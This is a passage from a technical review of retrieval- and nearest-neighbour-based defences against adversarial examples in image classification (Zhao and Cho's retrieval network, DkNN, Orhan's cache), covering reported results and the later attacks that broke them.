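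Zhao and Cho added local mixup to address this. It draws random weights, with every combination equally likely, blends both the feature vectors and their labels using those weights, and trains $g$ on the result. In the example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the vector $(2.1,\,1.4)$ with a label of 80% cat and 20% dog. Ordinary mixup, an earlier training method, blends pairs of images from anywhere in the training set, whereas local mixup covers only the regions that the classifier's inputs will come from when it uses retrieval.

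Local mixup helped only modestly. With $K=5$ on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 72.6% to 75.6%, and accuracy under one iterative attack from 45.5% to 48.1%. With $K=10$, clean accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.8%, but accuracy under the same attack fell from 55.3% to 54.4%. Zhao and Cho suggest that local mixup has more to cover when $K$ is larger, since five images form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Ordinary mixup gives little protection by itself. In *Mixup Inference* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained with it had less than 4% accuracy under untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. Most of the robustness Zhao and Cho measured must therefore come from the retrieval.

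They also tested a randomised version that retrieves a set several times larger than $K$ and picks $K$ images from it at random. Suppose an attack makes the ten nearest images all belong to the wrong class, but the next 40 belong to the right class. A network that uses the nearest ten receives only wrong images, while one that picks ten at random from all 50 receives two on average. The larger search takes more computation.

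### The databases and the two attack scenarios

The databases for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were their training sets, of 50,000 and about 1.3 million images respectively. Only the experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed in the street, used a separate collection. The network trained on 73,000 images and searched another 531,000. The early paper had used 100,000 of these extra images. All three databases were small by later standards, and locality-sensitive hashing on shortened feature vectors was enough to search them.

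Zhao and Cho assume that the database and the search engine are hidden from the attacker. This is a strong assumption for these experiments, since all three datasets are public and an attacker could simply download the likely database. They consider two scenarios:

- In the **direct attack**, the attacker knows everything except the database and the search engine, and attacks the output of the complete network.
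- In the **retrieval attack**, the attacker has the search extractor $\phi'$ and the classifier $g'$ originally trained with it. The attacker builds an adversarial example against this ordinary classifier and submits it to the retrieval network, where it may also disrupt the search.

In the retrieval attack, the attacker tries only to make $g'$ give a wrong answer. Despite the attack's name, the attacker does not try to make the search return any particular image. The attack is therefore defence-unaware, although the attacker has the exact extractor that the search uses.

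### Results

The table gives accuracy under the retrieval attack, at the largest perturbation tested for each method. The retrieval network used $K=10$ and local mixup. Iterative FGSM applies the fast gradient sign method in several small steps. ImageNet results are top-5 accuracies, the share of images whose correct class is among the five predicted as most probable.

| Dataset and attack | RMS change | Ordinary network | Retrieval network |
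|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 5.1/255 | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM | 2.3/255 | 2.6% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 2.3/255 | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| SVHN, unaltered | 0 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 7.2/255 | 21.6% | 43.5% |
| SVHN, iterative FGSM | 3.6/255 | 11.2% | 65.5% |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 3.6/255 | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 0 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
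| ImageNet, FGSM | 5.1/255 | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| ImageNet, iterative FGSM | 1.6/255 | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 1.6/255 | 0.2% | 35.7% |

The gains are large on the two datasets with ten classes and much smaller on ImageNet, where retrieval also lowers clean accuracy from 88.98% to 77.68%. Under FGSM with an RMS change of about 2.5/255, the retrieval network's ImageNet accuracy is 20.17%, compared with 15% for the ordinary network. Under iterative FGSM, the retrieval network's accuracy falls quickly as the RMS change grows, from 77.3% at 0.8/255 to 65.0% at 1.1/255 and 17.7% at 1.6/255.

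The DeepFool results are the least informative, although they look the best. On ImageNet, doubling the permitted change from 0.8/255 to 1.6/255 lowered the retrieval network's accuracy only from 35.74% to 35.71%. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools its target, in this scenario the ordinary classifier. Once it succeeds, it stops, even if the limit allows a larger change. Its examples therefore barely cross the ordinary classifier's decision boundary and often fail to fool a different system.

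A larger $K$ generally improved clean accuracy, but its effect under attack varied. On CIFAR-10, ten neighbours did better than five under all three methods. In the early SVHN experiment, ten gave higher clean accuracy (91.9% versus 90.5%), but five did better under strong attacks. With iterative FGSM at $\epsilon=0.08$, accuracy was 26.4% with five neighbours, 18.4% with ten and 0.35% for the ordinary network.

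In the direct attack, the retrieval network was more accurate than the ordinary one against every attack method on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was least accurate against L-BFGS, an attack that uses a powerful general-purpose optimiser. The direct attack also lowered its accuracy more overall than the retrieval attack on these two datasets. On ImageNet, however, FGSM and DeepFool were more effective as retrieval attacks.

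Zhao and Cho tested the Carlini-Wagner attack separately, as a direct attack. It broke the network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and random selection then restored much of the accuracy. In these tests the attack stopped as soon as the wrong class had the highest score. The resulting examples lie close to the decision boundary, so a different random choice of neighbours can easily change the predicted class. On ImageNet, Zhao and Cho also required the wrong class to win by a clear margin, and random selection did worse as the attack became stronger.

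### Comparison with other defences

A final experiment compares several ImageNet defences under PGD, with the same perturbation ratio of 0.06 as in the web-image tests.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Crop ensemble | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Image quilting | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Total variation minimisation | 60.9% | 32.5% |
| Retrieval network with random selection | 60.1% | 28.4% |
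| Retrieval network | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 52.8% | 24.5% |
| None | 69.5% | 3.1% |

The crop ensemble averages predictions over random crops of the image. Total variation minimisation drops random pixels and fills in a smoother picture. Quilting rebuilds the image from stored patches. All three defences outperform the retrieval network. Zhao and Cho say retrieval could be combined with such defences but leave this to future work.

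By the time the comparison appeared in 2019, other researchers had already broken most of the strongest defences in it. Athalye and colleagues had defeated cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar raw scores to an image and its adversarial version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced its accuracy to 0.6% with an attack that aimed for a chosen wrong class. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that it may add some robustness, but far less than its inventors had reported. They also warned that results under PGD depend heavily on the attack's settings. The comparison therefore ranks the defences against one version of PGD and is little guide to how they would rank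 against attackers who adapt to each.

The paper's results show that 25.9% overstates the retrieval network's robustness. The comparison uses the direct attack and counts only the most probable class. In the retrieval attack, a single FGSM step with an RMS change of about 2.5/255 cut top-5 accuracy to 20.17%, and accuracy on the most probable class cannot be higher than that. This attack was simpler than PGD and used a smaller perturbation on typical images, but it did more damage because it targeted the extractor that controls the search.

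### Whether the non-differentiable search helps

Zhao and colleagues first conjectured that the search engine itself adds robustness, because a non-differentiable search makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. In 2018, Zhao and Cho said they believed it had this benefit, and in 2019 they stated it without qualification. None of the papers tests the claim by comparing the network with a version whose search is differentiable.

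A search can make a classifier more stable whether or not the attacker can compute a gradient. Non-differentiability alone can only produce gradient masking.

The ImageNet results suggest gradient masking. FGSM and DeepFool sometimes did worse as direct attacks than when they targeted only the ordinary classifier, although an attacker who knows more about the network should do at least as well. This is probably because the direct attack holds the neighbours fixed. The input then affects the output only through the attention weights, so the gradient does not show how to change the neighbours. The retrieval attack avoids this problem because it works on a network without a search.

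The ImageNet network also had $\phi=\phi'$, and its final layers started from those of the ordinary classifier. Attacking the ordinary classifier was therefore similar to attacking the retrieval network with gradients that ignore the blend, which is how Athalye and colleagues bypass many non-differentiable defences. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhao and Cho trained $\phi$ and $g$ from scratch, so the two networks had less in common and attacks on the ordinary classifier worked less well against the retrieval network.

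The retrieval network resisted the Boundary attack especially well, which is some evidence that gradient masking is not the whole explanation. The attack uses no gradients and works from the combined effect of the search and the classifier. But it improves with more queries, the paper does not report the number of queries, and the ImageNet test covered only 200 images.

Attacks have weakened similar defences. PixelDefend also moves an input towards the image manifold before classification, but uses a generative model instead of a database. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and considered an attack on the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also attacked Defense-GAN, a related system, on MNIST. Their practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time, but they found adversarial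 examples on the generator's manifold, which even a perfect projection would have left unchanged.

Random selection can also hide useful gradients, because a gradient computed for one random choice may not apply to the next. Attackers get round this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. Athalye and colleagues used this method on a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. They reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 32.8% under its developers' strongest attack. Zhao and Cho do not describe a comparable attack on their random selection, so the improvement from 25.9% to 28.4% may not hold under one.

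### The attack that nobody ran

Zhao and Cho never gave an attacker the database. With it, an attacker could choose stored images $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from a wrong class and look for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that brings the input close to them in the search space:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\phi'(x+\delta)-\phi'(z_k)\|^2$$

This objective is differentiable, because $\phi'$ is a neural network and only the ranking of neighbours is non-differentiable. Minimising it moves the input's feature vector towards the average of the chosen vectors. If those vectors form a tight group, the search will probably return them or other images of the same class. The attacker can then add the classification loss to adjust the attention weights.

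If the attacker succeeds, the hull works in their favour. In the earlier example, the network could not answer "dog" because all three retrieved images were cats. If the attacker causes three dogs to be retrieved instead, and $g$ classifies the region between them correctly, the network cannot answer "cat", whatever the attention weights. The published experiments do not settle whether an attacker can move the feature vector far enough to do this within a small pixel budget.

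No later study appears to have run this attack on the 2019 network. Dubey and colleagues include the network's 25.9% in their comparison, but aim their defence-aware attacks only at their web-image system. The closest later work is Braakman's 2025 master's thesis from Delft, *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*. Braakman points out that Zhao and Cho used a small network with a non-differentiable search, and replaces the search with a softmax over the similarities between the input and every stored image, so a gradient can pass through the whole system. The attacker knows all the parameters and can read the database but cannot change it.

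With only one or two stored images per ImageNet class, Braakman reports 80.1% clean accuracy and 64.7% under PGD. This suggests that retrieval can help even when the attacker can differentiate through it, but it doesn't show that the 2019 network's defence works, because Braakman uses much stronger pretrained extractors and no learned attention matrix. Masking is also still possible with a differentiable formula, because as the softmax becomes sharper, it approaches a hard choice of neighbours and its gradient can again become too small to guide an attack. Braakman therefore also tests the system with a black-box attack.

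## Nearest-neighbour votes from every layer of a network

Zhao and Cho's network makes one search with one feature extractor, so an attacker needs to mislead only that search. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, runs a separate search at every layer of an ordinary trained classifier and adds up the neighbours' votes. It searches the classifier's own training set, and the classifier needs no retraining.

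Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract description of the image, and a small change to the pixels can grow at every step until the last layer gives the wrong class. The design relies on this growth, because it means that the first layers' output for an adversarial example should still be similar to their output for images of the right class. If the neighbours found in early layers have different labels from those found in late layers, the training data do not support the prediction.

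### From votes to a credibility score

DkNN first passes every training image through the network and stores the output of each layer. For a new input $x$, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar output at each layer, measured by the angle between the vectors. Papernot and McDaniel use $k=75$ and locality-sensitive hashing. For each class $j$, DkNN then counts the neighbours that disagree:

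$$n_j(x)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\big(\text{number of neighbours whose label is not } j\big)$$

A count of 20 might be normal for one dataset and unusually high for another, so DkNN compares each count with those from a calibration set of labelled images (750 for MNIST) not used for training or testing. DkNN computes the count for each calibration image's true label. The empirical p-value $p_j(x)$ is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as $n_j(x)$.

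DkNN predicts the class with the highest p-value, which is called the prediction's **credibility**. Its **confidence** is one minus the second-highest p-value. More votes never lower a class's p-value, so apart from ties, the prediction is the class with the most votes across all layers, and the calibration set affects only the credibility and confidence scores.

The MNIST network has four layers, so each digit receives 300 votes. Suppose an unaltered six has 297 neighbours labelled "six" and three labelled "five". The count for "six" is the number of neighbours with a different label, which is 3. If 255 of the 750 calibration digits have a count of 3 or more, the p-value for "six" is 255/750 = 0.34. The count for "five" is 297, and if no calibration digit has a count that high, its p-value is 0. DkNN predicts "six" with a credibility of 0.34 and a confidence of 1.

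An attacker now alters the digit, and the votes change:

| Layer | Votes for "six" | Votes for "five" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 125 | 175 |

The count is now 125 for "five" and 175 for "six". If 15 calibration digits have a count of at least 125 and 6 have a count of at least 175, the p-values are 0.02 for "five" and 0.008 for "six". DkNN predicts "five" with a confidence of 0.992 but a credibility of only 0.02. Confidence compares the predicted class with the other classes and stays high if they are all even less plausible, so credibility is the more useful warning.

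A nearly unanimous vote can have a credibility of only 0.34 because credibility is a rank among calibration images, most of which also have nearly unanimous votes. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST system in 2020, a digit with about 98% of its neighbours in the predicted class had a credibility of about 0.275.

### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Its accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's. They then built adversarial examples against the ordinary network and submitted them to DkNN, so the attacks were defence-unaware. Each limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

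| Dataset and attack | Limit | Ordinary network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST, iterative FGSM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, iterative FGSM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB, FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB, iterative FGSM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
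| GTSRB, Carlini-Wagner | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack are high for the same reason as the DeepFool results in the previous section. The examples barely cross the ordinary network's decision boundary, so few of their neighbours belong to the wrong class and the vote often recovers the right one. Iterative FGSM keeps perturbing the images until it reaches its limit, and DkNN then misclassifies more than 80% of them on every dataset.

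The results also depend on which layers vote. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, left out the earliest layers and used two later ones. Ordinary PGD against the network then reduced DkNN's accuracy from 98.78% to 0.06% on MNIST, with a limit of 80/255, and from 91.78% to 0.06% on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. When they tested the layers of the CIFAR-10 network one at a time, deeper layers had higher clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack. The early layers therefore seem to provide most of the protection.

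Papernot and McDaniel also designed a defence-aware attack for an attacker who has the training set. For each input, the attacker picks a guide image $g$ from another class, the one whose first-layer output is closest to the input's. The attacker then looks for a small perturbation that makes the two outputs match:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f_1(x+\delta)-f_1(g)\|\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

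where $f_1$ is the first layer. This succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at a limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless considered DkNN robust to it, because many of the successful images looked ambiguous to a person or had come to resemble the wrong digit. They argued that a fixed limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of robustness if it permits such images.

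That argument concerns the attack's successes. There is good reason to think its low success rate on MNIST reflects a weak attack. The attack tries to reproduce the whole first-layer output of a single image and relies on the later layers' outputs matching as a result. But DkNN adds up votes across layers, so an attacker doesn't need to win every layer. On MNIST, an attacker who wins all 150 votes in the last two layers needs only one more from the first two.

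### Making the vote differentiable

In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner built an attack that targets the votes directly. A training image gets a vote at a layer if it is among the $k$ nearest, which is the same as lying within some distance $\eta$ of the input. To obtain a usable gradient, they replaced this yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold:

$$\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-au}}$$

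The attacker chooses $m$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda}w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|-\eta_\lambda\big)$$

where $f_\lambda$ is the network up to layer $\lambda$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for images of the wrong class, which the attacker wants inside the threshold, and −1 for images of the right class. For DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner used 75 images from a single wrong class, chosen because their first-layer outputs were closest to the input's. To save time, they fixed each $\eta_\lambda$ at the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour.

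The sigmoid directs the attack towards votes that it can change. With the chosen steepness of $a=4$ and a threshold of 0.5, the curve has a slope of 1 for an image exactly at the threshold, 0.42 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. Images close to gaining a vote therefore contribute most to the gradient. An image already well inside the threshold has little influence, since moving it closer would not add a vote.

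The tests used MNIST, with all 60,000 training digits as the database. The table compares the sigmoid attack with the earlier first-layer attack. Lengths are Euclidean. In the rows with an attack, the average lengths and credibilities cover only successful adversarial examples.

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Average length | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | 0 | 0.66 |
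| First-layer | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| First-layer | length of about 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | length of about 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| First-layer | no fixed length | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | no fixed length | 0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

With changes limited to 0.2 per pixel, DkNN had looked almost unharmed under the first-layer attack, but the sigmoid attack cut its accuracy to 17.44%. At a limit of 0.3, the sigmoid attack cut accuracy to zero. When the length of the perturbation was not fixed, the sigmoid attack fooled DkNN on every digit with an average length of 2.16, an RMS change of about 20/255. MNIST digits remain readable after this change because they are almost pure black and white, though it would be a large change for a photograph.

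Sitawarin and Wagner also showed the neighbours of one altered image of a six at each layer. Most were still sixes in the first layer, but most were fives in the later layers, and nearly all were fives in the last. The layers disagreed, which is what DkNN is designed to detect, but the later layers' votes for five outnumbered the first layer's votes for six.

A plain vote over raw pixels was 95.74% accurate on unaltered digits and 85.14% accurate under the same attack, limited to 0.2 per pixel. This fits the earlier finding that feature extractors amplify small changes. But Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that a per-pixel limit suited a classifier based on Euclidean distance poorly, and their stronger 2020 attack fooled pixel votes with much shorter perturbations than the original attack did.

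### Two later attacks

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to predict the share of neighbours belonging to each class, then ran standard gradient attacks through this network in place of the vote. The attacks reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with an average perturbation length of 1.49, less than half that of the sigmoid attack at 0.2 per pixel.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, used a loss that needs neither a distance threshold nor an imitation network. For each class $c$, the attacker finds the $K$ nearest training images of that class and computes $S_c$, the exponential of their average similarity to the input. The attacker then maximises

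$$-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c}$$

where $y$ is the right class. The loss rises when the input moves away from its own class or towards any other. They tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255. When the vote used one middle layer, their attack left 35.1% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for AdvKNN and 60.7% for the sigmoid attack. Adding the same loss to adversarial training raised the 35.1% to 42.7%.

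AdvKNN and the sigmoid attack were designed for this kind of defence and had worked well on MNIST, but both overestimated the robustness of votes from two layers of the adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 54.1% under AdvKNN and 54.9% under the sigmoid attack, whereas Wang, Chen and Hero had measured 46.7% for what appears to be the same system under ordinary PGD, which ignores the vote. The ASK attack reduced accuracy to 41%. The network's own output was about 32% accurate under PGD, so the vote may still improve on adversarial training alone, unless a better attack removes the difference.

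### Using credibility to reject inputs

DkNN sometimes predicts the wrong class, but a defender could refuse any input with low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on this use than on the recovered accuracy. On adversarial traffic signs, credibility was usually below 0.5, while the ordinary network often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and its iterative version. Credibility was also low on unfamiliar images. When the MNIST system received pictures of letters, its credibility averaged 6%, while the ordinary network's top probability averaged 33%. For the SVHN system and photographs from CIFAR-10, the figures were 15% and 52%. Several test images with a high-credibility "wrong" prediction turned out to have wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

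Rejecting inputs with low credibility can also reject unaltered ones. Unaltered inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so their true labels have p-values below 0.1 at most about 10% of the time. An input's credibility is at least as high as its true label's p-value, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects up to about 10% of unaltered inputs, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects up to about half.

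With a threshold of 0.1, Sitawarin and Wagner found that accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy dataset. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 led to the rejection of 47.54% of unaltered digits.

The thresholds still missed many attacks. With a threshold of 0.1, 28% of the sigmoid attack's examples passed when the limit on changes was 0.2 per pixel, and 43% passed when it was 0.3. Since the attack fooled DkNN on every digit at the 0.3 limit, about 43% of all digits received a wrong label without being rejected, although the attack was not designed to raise credibility. The 0.5 threshold rejected many unaltered digits but still caught only 71.42% of the AdvKNN examples.

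In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tested an attacker who aims for high credibility. They changed their newer attack to accept an adversarial example only if enough of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class.

| Required credibility | Average length | RMS change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 16/255 |
| At least 0.275 | 3.39 | 31/255 |
| 1 (all neighbours in the wrong class) | 4.03 | 37/255 |

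Requiring a credibility of at least 0.275 nearly doubled the average length of the changes. People could clearly see them, and they contained recognisable features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility could be a good way to filter out attacks with a Euclidean limit on MNIST, but warned that a better attack might prove this wrong.

This is the best evidence in favour of credibility, but it is fairly narrow. The length of a change does not alone determine how the altered digit looks. The 2019 examples with a limit of 0.2 per pixel had an average length of 3.48, slightly more than 3.39, but their changes were spread over the whole image and usually did not make the digit resemble a different one. Li and colleagues, who also limited the change per pixel, reached an average credibility of 0.46 with an average length of 3.0. An attacker who spreads the change out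 may therefore get high credibility without making the digit look like a different one, and the 2020 test did not cover such attacks.

*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) describes networks trained to keep images of different classes mixed together in the hidden layers while still separating them at the output. As attacks on SVHN grew stronger and accuracy fell, DkNN's credibility followed accuracy more closely for these networks than for ordinary ones. The attacks targeted the network, not the neighbour votes, and the researchers explicitly did not claim robustness to adversarial examples.

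On harder datasets, DkNN is a mediocre detector even when the attacker is unaware of it. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) trained a simple classifier to recognise adversarial examples from DkNN's p-values and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random unaltered image. Guessing gives 50%. Against PGD, DkNN reached 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 79.1% on SVHN and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The paper's own detector, which examines how strongly individual training images influence a prediction, reached at least 96% on all three.

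These DkNN figures come from the last hidden layer alone, because using every layer gave "very poor results". This is probably because early layers of a network for photographs respond to colours and edges, so even an unaltered image has neighbours from many classes in those layers. Unaltered images then also have a high count of disagreeing neighbours, and an adversarial example stands out less.

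*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared DkNN with several other detectors on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The tests included an attack that smooths the neighbour counts, much as the sigmoid attack does, and shifts them from the right class to a wrong one across all layers. DkNN did well in some tests and failed in others. The paper's own detector also uses neighbour counts from every layer, but it checks whether the counts at each layer are typical for the predicted class, so it can allow for layers where neighbours normally disagree. It outperformed DkNN in almost every case.

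## A cache of training images, first reported robust and then broken

DkNN searches every layer of a network and gives each neighbour one vote, however close it is to the input. Orhan's 2018 cache model uses only a few layers near the output and bases its decision on every stored image, weighting more similar images more heavily. Orhan designed it mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, because the layers just before the output contain information about the class that the output lacks. Robustness to adversarial examples seemed to be a side benefit.

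### How the cache decides

The cache holds a key and a value for each stored training image. The key $\mu_k$ is the output of the chosen layers for that image, scaled to length 1. The value $v_k$ is the label, written as a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other (a one-hot vector). For a new input $x$ with feature vector $\phi(x)$, each stored image receives a weight, and the cache averages the labels using these weights:

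$$\sigma_k(x)=e^{\theta\,\phi(x)^\top\mu_k},\qquad p_{\text{cache}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_k v_k\,\sigma_k(x)}{\sum_k\sigma_k(x)}$$

The dot product $\phi(x)^\top\mu_k$ measures similarity, and $\theta$ controls how quickly a cached image's weight falls as its similarity to the input falls. Suppose the cache holds one cat image with a dot product of 0.90 and two dog images with 0.85 each. With $\theta=10$, each dog has $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of the cat's weight, so the probabilities are 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog. With $\theta=90$, each dog has only about 1% of the cat's weight, and the probability of cat rises to 0.98. A low $\theta$ makes the cache behave like a vote among many images, and a high $\theta$ like 1-NN.

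The cache can also share the decision with the network's own output:

$$p(y\mid x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{cache}}(y\mid x)$$

If the network gives the cat a probability of 0.3 and $\lambda=0.5$, mixing in the sharper cache raises it to 0.64. Setting $\lambda=1$ uses only the cache. Adding the cache requires no training; Orhan chose $\theta$ between 10 and 90 and $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9 by trying values on held-out images. *Tip-Adapter* (2022) later used a similar cache, with exponential weights and a mixture, to adapt CLIP to new classes from a few labelled images, aiming for accuracy.

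On CIFAR-10, with 90,000 stored items, the mixture reduced the error of a 32-layer network from 7.74% to 7.01%. The cache alone had an error of 11.13%. Layers close to the output made the best keys, while using raw pixels as keys generally made the mixture less accurate than the network alone.

### The CIFAR-10 tests

Orhan attacked the 32-layer network without a cache in four ways, using 250 CIFAR-10 test images. The first two attacks were FGSM and its iterative version. The third set a single pixel to the highest or lowest value in the image, trying one pixel after another, and the fourth blurred the image increasingly. Each attack stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, and Orhan then tested the cache models on the altered images. The table gives each model's accuracy on these images, and its last column shows a 20-layer network without a cache. Perturbation sizes are average Euclidean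 lengths relative to the image.

| Attack | Size | Attacked network | Network and cache | Cache alone | Different network, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.064 | 5.2% | 72.8% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.014 | 5.2% | 68.4% | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| Single pixel | 0.044 | 9.8% | 58.8% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Blur | 0.224 | 2.8% | 56.0% | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The rise from 5.2% to 83.2% under iterative FGSM was smaller than the rise to 89.2% from switching to another undefended network (last column). Switching networks beat the cache alone under three of the four attacks. Like the DeepFool examples in earlier tests, the altered images had barely crossed the first network's decision boundary.

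Two of the three conference reviewers of Orhan's paper raised this problem. One suspected that the results mostly reflected poor transfer between models, and the other asked whether the attacks could target the cache models directly. Orhan did directly attack the cache alone, and reported that the attacks found no adversarial images.

That result is hard to believe. Single-pixel and blurred images made to attack the bare network also fooled the cache used on its own, 31% and 39% of the time respectively, although it misclassifies only about 11% of unaltered images. Some single-pixel changes therefore fool the cache, and an attack that tries the pixels one by one should have found them. The blur attack could use a filter as wide as the whole picture, which leaves little more than a patch of colour, and it seems unlikely that any classifier could still recognise every object.

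*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, similarly notes that an attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so at that limit no classifier can do better than guessing. Orhan's FGSM search went up to a step size of 0.5.

Gradient masking could explain why the FGSM and iterative FGSM attacks failed. If the two dogs in the earlier example had dot products of 0.60 instead of 0.85, their combined probability with $\theta=90$ would be about four in a trillion. The gradient would be almost zero and could be rounded to zero. But the single-pixel and blur attacks use no gradients, so masking cannot explain why they failed too. A fault in the test is more likely.

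Orhan attributed the reported robustness to the cache making the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the image. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each class probability changes with each pixel value, had a smaller average size over the CIFAR-10 test images with a cache than without one. This is only weak evidence of robustness, since defensive distillation had also made the probabilities less sensitive to small changes and still failed.

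### The same idea on ImageNet

Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, gave the cache a harder test. They stored a key for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, taken from one of the later layers of a 50-layer network, and let the cache decide alone. They attacked with ten steps of PGD, aimed at a chosen wrong class, in three settings:

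- In the **gray-box** setting, the attacker targets the bare 50-layer network and submits the result to the cache.
- In the **black-box** setting, the attacker targets a smaller, 18-layer network instead.
- In the **white-box** setting, the attacker targets the cache itself and has all the stored keys. The formula is smooth and involves no search, so PGD can follow its gradient directly.

The table gives the results from the 2020 revision of the paper, at a relative perturbation size of 0.06. The last two rows are for a network that was trained differently, as discussed below.

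| Model | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.8% | – | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Cache with its features | 64.1% | 17.0% | 55.2% | 0.1% |
| Network trained on stylised images | 76.6% | – | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Cache with its features | 69.5% | 33.6% | 63.2% | 0.1% |

The white-box attack removed practically all of the cache's accuracy in only ten steps and with no special technique. The gray-box accuracy of 17.0% is a real gain over zero, but the cache protects only against an attacker who is unaware of it, and it lowers clean accuracy by 11.7 percentage points. The 17.0% may also slightly overstate the cache's robustness, since Orhan and Lake tuned $\theta$ for the gray-box setting.

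In the black-box setting, the cache was less accurate than the undefended network. It also did not reduce the attack's effect, since its accuracy fell 8.9 points from the clean figure while the network's fell 8.0. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends building transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the target. This attack was weak because the 18-layer network used to build it was evidently too different from the larger target for the images to transfer well.

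Orhan and Lake suggest that white-box robustness is probably much easier to achieve on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which might reconcile the two papers. But they ran no new attack on the CIFAR-10 cache, and a difference between the datasets would not resolve the contradictions in the earlier results. The perturbations also differed in size. In the 2019 version of their paper, which used the same relative Euclidean measure as Orhan, a gray-box attack of size 0.06 left the cache with 27.6% accuracy. The iterative FGSM images behind the 83.2% on CIFAR-10 had an average size of only 0.014.

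### One cache that seemed to survive

Orhan and Lake built caches from several of the network's layers. One cache, which used the softmax outputs (the class probabilities) as keys, largely withstood the white-box attack. They attributed this resistance to gradient masking.

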